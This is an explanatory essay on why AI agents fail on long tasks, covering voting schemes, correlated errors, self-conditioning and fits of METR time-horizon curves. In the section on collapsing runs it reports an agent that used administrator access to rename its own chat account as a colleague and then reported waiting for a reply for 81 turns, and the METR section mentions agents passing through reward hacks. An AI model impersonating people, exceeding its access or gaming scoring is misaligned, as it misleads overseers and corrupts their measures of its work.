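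The system first splits the task into the smallest possible steps, so that each call to the language model covers a single move. The model receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so the earlier moves can't confuse the model. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, because it had the lowest expected total cost among the commercial models they compared.

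The system then samples answers for each move, counting identical ones as votes, until one answer leads every other by k votes. It discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, because such answers often indicated faulty reasoning. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones. Discarding an answer adds little work, since the system only has to resample a single move.

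A short argument gives the chance that the vote picks the right answer. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of w. The odds of a right decision are therefore pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ, which makes its probability:

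1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 80% of the time, for example, requiring a lead of three votes makes the decision right 98.5% of the time. The chance that every decision in a run is right is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. The table gives the result for all 1,048,575 moves.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
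| 99% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.8% | almost 0 | 1% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. At 99% accuracy, that would have given about a one in three chance of a perfect run. But their measurements showed higher accuracy, with roughly one error in 1,000 for short answers. They also calculated that, if errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. That implies an error rate of at most about one in 700, at which the formula gives a better than 99% chance of a perfect run.

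This reliability takes little extra computation. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes takes about three votes per step and, at 99.8% accuracy, lengthens the 50% horizon from 346 steps to about 86 million. Each further vote of required lead multiplies the horizon by about 500. The number of votes needed per step therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, whereas Google's engineers warned that each improvement in reliability might take far more resources than the last.

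The price is this low only because the work is split so finely. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two calls would seldom produce the same series, and few votes would be usable. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, at 99.8% accuracy per move, a usable vote costs about seven times as much per move when each call makes 1,000 moves as when it makes one, and about 500 million times as much when each call makes 10,000.

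Voting also makes step accuracy more valuable. When an answer must lead by three votes to win, halving the error rate of a single vote makes the horizon eight times as long, compared with twice as long under the simple formula. And if the most common answer to a step is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. MAKER strongly supports the claim that agents can complete long tasks with mediocre models, but it gives little reason to think that errors no longer matter.

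### Where repair runs out

MAKER had the strategy for the puzzle from the start. Cognizant describes its achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan", but many long jobs consist largely of finding the plan. In the billing example, nobody can hand out two hundred edits until someone has worked out where the program handles times. Meyerson and colleagues respond by treating the splitting of the task as a step that agents also vote on. In an early experiment, their agents broke multiplication problems into smaller ones by themselves. They solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and succeeded 95% of the time with six-digit numbers. Multiplication is an easy case, however, because schools already teach a way to divide it up.

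Dividing the work among more agents also doesn't make the decisions independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes this problem for VAT, a sales tax. An agent that misclassifies a sale may then choose the wrong country, tax rate and exemption, and adding agents doesn't shorten the chain of decisions. Each later step can follow correctly from the earlier mistake, so a vote on that step alone will approve it.

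Errors that voters share are harder to correct, and MAKER's own run contained an example. Most moves needed only three or four votes, but step 10,241 needed 18 because several answers made the same mistake. The disks on each peg were listed from bottom to top, and the published samples show that these answers mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. But they wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the system counted them as different answers and the wrong vote split. If 60% of the votes on a single step had gone to one wrong answer, the whole run would have had only a 23% chance of success.

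Meyerson and colleagues' earlier tests could not have ruled out rare shared errors. In two sets of answers to the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. But with an error rate of around one in 1,000, each set contained only about ten errors, too few to reveal a shared error that affects one move in a million. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than they would be if errors were independent, until the rules for discarding suspect answers removed some of these cases.

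Shared errors are common on harder work. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among a model's repeated answers to the same question. By its formula, nine votes with a correlation of 0.53 are worth about as much as 1.7 independent ones. The answers are correlated because the questions differ in difficulty, which helps explain why voting did so well on the Towers of Hanoi, where nearly every move is equally easy. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a majority of 30 AI workers failed, or the vote tied, on 23 of 55 coding tasks. On at least one task, all 30 failed.

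Using different models as voters gives only limited protection against shared errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that repeated judgments by one model are nearly copies of each other, and that different models, even from different companies, share many errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents shared errors with a hidden state that changes every voter's error rate at once. If that state made most voters choose the same wrong answer on one step in 10,000, the 50% horizon could not exceed about 6,930 steps, however many votes the system collected.

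Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each voter, so that an odd feature of one wording doesn't cause them all to make the same error. That could fix errors like the one at step 10,241, but it won't supply a fact that the model doesn't know. Arbuzov and colleagues likewise say that voting corrects reasoning errors, which vary from one attempt to the next, but not gaps in knowledge, which produce the same error every time.

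Some steps also have no easy check. MAKER could count votes because two correct answers were identical, whereas two programmers who fix the same fault will rarely write the same code. A language model can judge whether two fixes are equivalent, but it can also be wrong. Asking the agent to review its own work is easier still, but *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning unless the model gets information from outside. An agent learns something new from a failed test, but often not from rereading the same text.

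*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and its working environment together at intervals. When a run goes wrong, the agent returns to an earlier point and tries again, with notes on what failed. This raised success rates across several models. However, some actions can't be undone. The method works only for an environment that the system controls, so it could restore a billing database but not recall invoices that customers had already received.

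A small share of irreversible actions is enough to limit the horizon. Suppose that 2% of an agent's steps are irreversible and that 1% of all steps are wrong. Even if the agent repairs every other error, one step in 5,000 will be an error it can't undo, which caps the 50% horizon at about 3,466 steps. Irreversible steps need a check before the agent acts, such as a vote, a trial run on copied data or a request for human review. MAKER votes before each move, so its approach doesn't depend on being able to undo one. If the check is good and irreversible steps are rare, it is practical to check each one extensively.

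### Cheap checking as the scarce resource

If repair works this well in the cases where it works, the argument's third premise needs rewording. Small reductions in the number of uncorrected errors greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish, and higher per-step accuracy is only one way to achieve those reductions. The limit on unsupervised work then depends less on how often a model is wrong than on how easily an external check can detect its errors.

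Travel planning shows how much an outside check can add. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, reports results from one benchmark. GPT-4 produced an acceptable itinerary 0.6% of the time, although it met the individual requirements far more often. Stronger reasoning models raised the success rate to about 10%, and combining them with separate programs that checked the plans against the requirements raised it to about 65%. Travel planning suits such checkers because a program can easily verify a budget or a date. The review also describes a "verification gap" on more general tasks, where agents that produced several attempts could not reliably pick the one that had worked.

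A useful check has to take much less effort than redoing the step by hand, and it has to catch errors that the agent would miss. Software often has such checks, since a compiler or a test suite runs in seconds and its result does not depend on the model's misconceptions. Legal opinions and business plans mostly lack them, and finding a mistake in one can take an expert nearly as long as writing it. On this view, two jobs with the same number of steps and the same error rate can have very different horizons, and a better test suite may do more than a better model to extend how long an agent can work unsupervised.

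Step accuracy matters most where checks are weak. In the billing job, tests can confirm that the program converts every stored time to the right zone, but not which zone each customer's contract specifies, unless someone has already read the contracts. If the agent misreads a contract, it may well write a test that contains the same mistake, and the test will pass.

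## Whether the error rate rises, holds or falls during a long task

The formulas for avoiding and repairing errors both use one error rate for the whole task, so their predictions for long jobs can be badly wrong if accuracy changes along the way. Suppose three agents each complete the 200-step billing job correctly 13% of the time. The first has a 1% risk of a ruinous error at every step. The second's risk climbs steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over the job, and the third's falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. Nobody could tell them apart by their success rates on this job, but their results would differ on a job of 400 steps. The first would succeed 1.8% of the time. The second would succeed about 0.2% of the time if its risk kept climbing at the same pace, and the third about 5% of the time if its risk levelled off at 0.5%.

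How an agent performs after its first mistake also matters, unless that mistake has already ruined the job. An agent that can repair mistakes is still unlikely to recover if it keeps making new ones. Evidence that errors lead to more errors would therefore strengthen the case for avoiding the first one. It would also mean that engineers cannot treat the repair rate as independent of step accuracy.

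Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, combine the two risks in a small model. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error but has not yet failed) or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no recovery, only about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about six in ten survive.

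These numbers are illustrative, but the model shows how the two views are compatible. With recovery at 25% per step, five in six contaminated runs recover before they fail, and the 50% horizon is about 153 steps. Halving the chance of contamination raises that horizon to about 290 steps, and doubling the chance of recovery raises it to about 270. In this model, repairing errors helps nearly as much as avoiding them, as long as an error doesn't make recovery harder.

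### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues ran the cleanest experiments on this question in 2025. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any error was a failure to carry out known instructions.

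All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Part of the difference may come from the first turn being easier, since the total starts at zero and no addition is needed. But accuracy also kept falling over later turns, which an easier first turn can't explain.

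Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. Accuracy might fall as the conversation grows, whatever it contains, or the model's earlier errors might make new ones more likely. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suspect it arises because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, which after many errors is another error.

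Using larger models fixed only the decline caused by task length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the history filled with mistakes. For these models, the risk of a first error hardly grew over 100 turns, but the risk of further errors rose after the first one.

Training models to reason at length before answering removed the effect, but asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not. At turn 100, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. They also suggest that old mistakes may have less influence because the system deletes the models' reasoning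 from earlier turns.

Among other remedies, asking models to check the earlier total every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly, far less than in the Towers of Hanoi run. One likely reason is that each voter here read the same history, mistakes included, whereas MAKER gave its voters only the last move and the current position. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped a lot, which fits this explanation.

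Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that answered without reasoning managed six at most. If accuracy was constant within a reply, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900. An ordinary test would miss that difference of about 0.04 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 ones. Sinha and colleagues also warn that a model could in theory learn to add a whole list at once without taking the steps in order.

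It is less clear how much of this carries over to real agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeatedly rewording the same failed search. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

### What success rates at different lengths can show

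Several 2026 studies compared success rates on short and long tasks. In the largest, *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, for 23,392 runs in all. The tasks would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. They concluded that success falls faster as tasks get longer than compounding errors would predict.

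The prediction treats medium tasks as two short ones in a row and long tasks as four. The paper tests it on two models. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have solved about 33% of long ones, but it solved 22.2%. Mistral Nemo should have solved 28.6% of medium tasks but solved 12.1%. Applying the same test to all ten models gives a different result. The table compares the observed averages with two versions of the prediction. It continues the paper's doubling by treating very long tasks as eight short ones.

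| Task length | Observed average | Prediction from the average model | Average of ten separate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.3% | – | – |
| Medium | 59.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% |
| Long | 50.5% | 33.9% | 45.6% |
| Very long | 52.1% | 11.5% | 29.0% |

The ten models solved an average of 50.5% of long tasks, compared with a prediction of 45.6% from raising each model's short-task success rate to the fourth power and averaging the results. Eight of the ten did better than compounding predicts. Raising the average success rate to the fourth power instead gives 33.9%, which is too low because it treats ten different models as one. A model that solves 93% of short tasks should still solve about 75% of long ones, while a model that solves 25% should solve almost none, and the average of such predictions is higher than the prediction for an average model. Success fell slightly faster than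 predicted from short to medium tasks and more slowly after that.

Khanal and colleagues sorted tasks by how long a person would need, so the slow decline is weak evidence that agents become more reliable as they work. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more took an agent only four to eight tool calls, hardly more than short tasks took. As tasks got longer, average scores with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Averages over all three kinds of work therefore combine tasks that grew longer for the agent with tasks that did not.

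Khanal and colleagues explain their result by saying that one error makes the next more likely. This can reduce an agent's chance of recovering, but for a given average error rate it leaves more runs with no errors. They also report that the model GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. Errors had little time to build up in those runs, so a simpler explanation is that longer tasks are harder from the start.

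In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) controlled length more tightly, using artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps whose results a program could check exactly. Nine models kept account balances, tracked a variable, edited a string of letters and followed a chain of hidden links with a search tool. Across 10,664 runs, the constant-risk curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the other eight, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some length and then collapsed.

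Such a collapse is clear in the only task that required agents to choose their own tool calls. Qwen2.5-72B followed every chain of four links and 87% of chains of eight. If its risk of failure per link had stayed constant, it should have followed about 76% of chains of sixteen, but it followed 13%. The success rates are multiples of 1/15, so each probably comes from only about fifteen runs, but chance can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

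Mittal also reports that step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But step accuracy can fall during a run even if the risk of a first error stays constant, because an early error can spoil the steps that depend on it. This would also explain how step accuracy could fall while overall success followed a constant-risk curve.

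From an average step accuracy of 0.61, Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step tasks. But raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 2%, and raising it to the hundredth gives practically zero. The published figures might be averages over separate curves, in which case they would mostly reflect a few combinations of model and task that almost never fail. Even if the projections are correct, they would be weak evidence about current agents, because the models tested, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, are small or old by late-2026 standards.

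Mittal found that cutting the history down to recent turns made success fall faster as tasks got longer, which seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that it helped in their running-sum task. That task needs only the last total, so older turns add nothing but old mistakes. Mittal suggests that in the newer tests, trimming removed earlier reasoning that the model still needed. Trimming history is therefore a good remedy only when someone knows which parts are useless.

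In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on more realistic work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by inserting steps or joining subtasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, success rates held steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks.

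This shape doesn't match a constant risk per step, which would reduce the success rate by the most percentage points at the start. But HORIZON measures length in levels of extension rather than steps, and one level can add several steps or a harder decision. A language model classified the failures and attributed many to poor division of the task into parts, forgotten instructions and lost information. These problems could make late steps riskier, or they could mean that a longer task needs a more complicated plan from the beginning.

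### Mistakes that stay in the work

A lower success rate on longer tasks doesn't by itself show that steps get harder. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose testing the agent on each part of a long task from a clean starting point, multiplying the success rates to predict the result for the whole, and comparing that prediction with the actual result. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, something beyond compounding must explain the gap, such as a cluttered history or damage from earlier edits.

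Peng and colleagues describe results from ChainSWE, a programming benchmark, that come close to this test. It contains 304 software faults in 100 chains of about three each. Agents fixed 58.9% of the faults when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. These are success rates for single faults, so compounding over the chain can't have lowered them. In 318 of 663 failures on later faults, the same system had fixed the same fault when it started from correct code. An agent's earlier work makes its later work harder, and the damage can lie in the code as well as in the conversation, so deleting the conversation would not undo the damage in the code.

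Measurements within ordinary agent runs show the same dependence. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by many models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They counted a step as wrong if it was a mistake given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any solution. The table shows how often a step was wrong, depending on the step before it.

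| Kind of work | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These figures show why average step accuracy is a poor input for the compounding formula. An agent with the software figures would get about 4.8% of its steps wrong in the long run, which the formula converts to a 25% chance of completing 28 steps, the average length of these runs, without a mistake. But the chance of a flawless run depends only on the 3% error rate after a correct step, so it is 0.97²⁸, or about 43%.

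The figures don't prove that one error causes the next, because hard tasks produce more errors throughout and a wrong step may only be a sign that the task is hard. Wang and colleagues make this objection to several results, including one in which GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They put more weight on a study that held the model and the task fixed. In that study, when one tool call departed from the standard solution, the chance that the next call also departed was 22.7 points higher. Together with the altered histories and ChainSWE, this result makes a good case that part of the effect is causal. The size of that part is uncertain, and it may be small for thinking models when the only trace of an error is in the conversation.

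### Runs that collapse

A per-step error rate hardly describes how some long runs fail. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, models make simple decisions over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Wang and colleagues report that every model tested had runs that derailed. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. These breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so running out of context was not the obvious cause.

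Wang and colleagues describe a similar collapse in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. One could count this as two or three errors or as more than eighty. Either way, the run had failed after the first few, and a check after ten turns without a reply would have prevented most of the waiting.

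If a model works well in some runs and collapses in others, its average success rate describes neither kind of run. Mixing the two kinds can also make the hazard seem to fall with time, as mixing easy and hard tasks does. Tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Khanal and colleagues cite a customer-service benchmark on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, GPT-4o would have solved about 2% of tasks in all eight of eight attempts. The actual share was 25%, which means that it reliably succeeded at some tasks and reliably failed at others.

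Better models do not necessarily collapse less often. To detect collapse, Khanal and colleagues flagged runs in which an agent began switching erratically between tools. On very long tasks, this happened in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax M2.5, two of their three strongest models, and in at most 4% of runs by any other model. They suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them. But they have not yet checked the flag against runs that people labelled as collapses, and it would miss an agent that repeats one useless call forever.

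### Which pattern fits which work

A constant risk of error fits best when each step is about equally hard and needs only a small amount of correct, current information. The Towers of Hanoi run met these conditions by design. Large models adding numbers after an error-free history also stayed close to a constant risk for 100 turns, and thinking models did so even when the history was full of errors. Many of Mittal's tests also fit a constant risk of a first error, although the models did badly after that error.

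The error rate seems to rise during a long task when agents must build on their own work. The evidence is strongest for ordinary models that can see their past mistakes and for programming agents working on code that contains their own faulty changes. There is weaker evidence that the risk of a first error rises. The sharp drops in performance in HORIZON and in the chains of hidden links suggest that it can, but harder plans or limits on how much a model can keep track of would produce the same drops.

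The risk of error could plausibly fall during a task when the most dangerous decisions, such as interpreting the request or choosing a plan, come at the start. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and mark where the fatal fault occurred. In half of them, it was within the first 18% of the run. If the risk were constant, half of the faults would come that early only if about 97% of all runs, including the successful ones, contained such a fault. But failed runs often continue long after the fault, as the one with Alex Turner did, which makes the fault look earlier than it would in a run of normal length. Rahman and colleagues found that first mistakes were spread widely over the course of a run. METR's survival curves can't settle the question either, because its tasks vary in difficulty. Chen and colleagues say it is still an open question whether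 any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

Artificial tasks such as the running sum leave out most of what allows agents to recover from errors. No failing test alerts the model to a wrong total, and scoring that requires a flawless run gives no credit for correcting it later. These tasks can measure how often a model errs and whether its errors make further errors more likely, but not how often it would complete a real job despite them. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the environment rejected illegal moves. A model with 27 billion parameters made at least one invalid call in each of its 20 attempts at a 16-step task. It still completed the task in 16 attempts, although the strict formula would count all 20 as failures.

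The benefit of recovery depends heavily on such feedback. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time. Even so, 72% of their runs with a mistake succeeded, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer noticed their mistakes more often, but only 19% of their runs with a mistake succeeded, since they seldom had a reliable way to confirm a fix. If each run contained at most one episode of error, recovery would make the horizon about 3.6 times as long in software engineering and only about 1.2 times as long in computer use.

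## What time-horizon measurements say about high reliability

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can finish. They are based on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are closer to paid work than adding up a list of numbers. But they give the task lengths at which an agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, and many employers would want 99% or better before they stopped checking its work. Estimating a 99% horizon from these figures depends on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length, which METR's data determine fairly well in the middle and poorly at the ends.

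### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. To measure each task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. They start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours and probably take someone who knows the code less time. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), about 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, and METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

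An agent then attempts each task in about six separate runs, and a program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which the agent gets a pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 analysis, Alexander Barry of METR gives the horizon at any other reliability p:

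horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR takes both its 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, so it doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes β about 0.8.

This procedure does not record when an agent went wrong. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) notes that, when the same method is applied to mathematics puzzles, the logistic curve is a convenient summary of results and does not describe how a model's reasoning fails.

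### The latest figures

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on the larger set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the agent could already do most of the tasks and few long ones were left to test it on. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

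METR published another update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier set. In the earlier plot, the horizon doubled every four months. METR found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

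A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR tested. METR (2026) says that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Why there is no published 99% horizon

METR says it stops at 80% because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. It also says the result would depend heavily on broken tasks and on choices in the analysis.

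To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds on at least 99% of tasks of a given length, a tester would need to see it pass 299 different tasks of that length without a failure. METR's January set had 228 tasks of all lengths. Running each task more often doesn't help much, since repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. Faulty scoring is just as serious. If scoring errors caused correct answers to be marked wrong on 2% of short tasks, a perfect agent would score 98% on them and appear to have no 99% horizon at all.

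Extending the fitted curve is also unsafe, as Barry's analysis shows. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. Barry edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the agent's record, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The 99% horizon calculated from the formula changes even more, from about 20 seconds to more than three and a half minutes.

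METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at very similar rates. This expectation is only about the growth rate, not the current length of the 99% horizon.

### A hazard that falls with task length

Ord's half-life model avoids the shallow-curve problem by assuming a constant hazard, which fixes the curve's shape in advance. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) tested that assumption by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for the lifetimes of machines and patients. Written in terms of the 50% horizon h, the curve is:

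P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The shape parameter k determines whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. At k = 1 it stays constant, and the formula becomes Ord's half-life. The hazard rises when k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1, as it does for a newborn animal once it has survived its first weeks. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the elapsed length doubles.

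Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, which changed Ord's mind. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as a simpler one. The value of k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Ord describes the models' values as clustering around 0.6.

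For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. An agent with a 10-hour horizon and a constant hazard would finish a 100-hour task about 0.1% of the time. With k = 0.6 it would succeed about 6% of the time, and with the human k of 0.37, about 20%.

Newer models had longer horizons because the curve's scale parameter improved, which is equivalent to cutting the hazard by the same proportion at every length. Their values of k were not consistently lower, and Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Barry's tests also support this, since a logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted unseen results better than curves with a separate slope for each.

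Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because it had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A more human-like k would have explained this, but Hamilton's estimate of its k was similar to other models', while its scale had come close to the human value. Ord thought the data for any single model might be too noisy. Hamilton also warns that k and scale are correlated and that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for older models that failed almost every task.

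Hamilton interprets the low human k as a sign that people correct their errors better. On this reading, someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. A low k could also come from combining people of different abilities, which was one of the explanations Ord gave in 2025 for the human curve.

### A 10-hour agent at 99%

The table applies these curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The logistic row uses GPT-5's slope.

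| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 3 hours 13 minutes | 91 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 74 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 91 minutes | 26 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Logistic | 1 hour 49 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |

At 80% reliability, the longest time-horizon estimate is about twice the shortest. At 99%, it is about 17 times the shortest, with estimates ranging from 31 seconds to about nine minutes. Hamilton's own estimates of k for leading models account for most of that range. The difference matters in practice because a manager could plausibly hand over nine-minute jobs without checking them, while a 31-second job is hardly worth describing to an agent.

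The gap between the logistic and Weibull estimates depends on the slopes chosen. It is about fourfold here, but Ord puts it at twentyfold, which would make the logistic estimate about ten minutes. Ord calls this "a crucial difference" because much useful work needs 99% reliability.

The data can't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven, while a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Barry found that the two predicted held-out results about equally well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before looking at the data, and Hamilton finds it a more natural account of how agents fail. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

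The Weibull curve can't be taken literally for very short tasks either. People in METR's earlier data had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. With k = 0.37, the curve implies that they fail nearly 3% of one-second tasks. Barry cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. The curve may therefore overstate how often people fail very easy tasks, and it could do the same for agents.

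Barry also tried a logistic curve with a ceiling, which multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on even the easiest tasks. Under that curve, there is a 99% horizon but no 99.9% horizon, because predicted success never exceeds 99.5%, however short the task. The curve predicted new results about as well as the original, as did others he compared. If agents have such a ceiling, making them better at long tasks won't get them to 99.9% on short ones. That would require finding out why they fail easy tasks.

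### What this does to the value of small gains

Cuts in the hazard are worth more if it falls during a task, and the Weibull formula shows by how much. Halving the hazard at every point halves the exponent. The agent then reaches 50% when (t/h)^k equals 2 instead of 1, so its horizon is multiplied by:

2^(1/k)

Halving the hazard multiplies the horizon by 2 when k = 1 and by about 3.2 when k = 0.6. With k = 0.6, cutting the hazard by about a third doubles the horizon.

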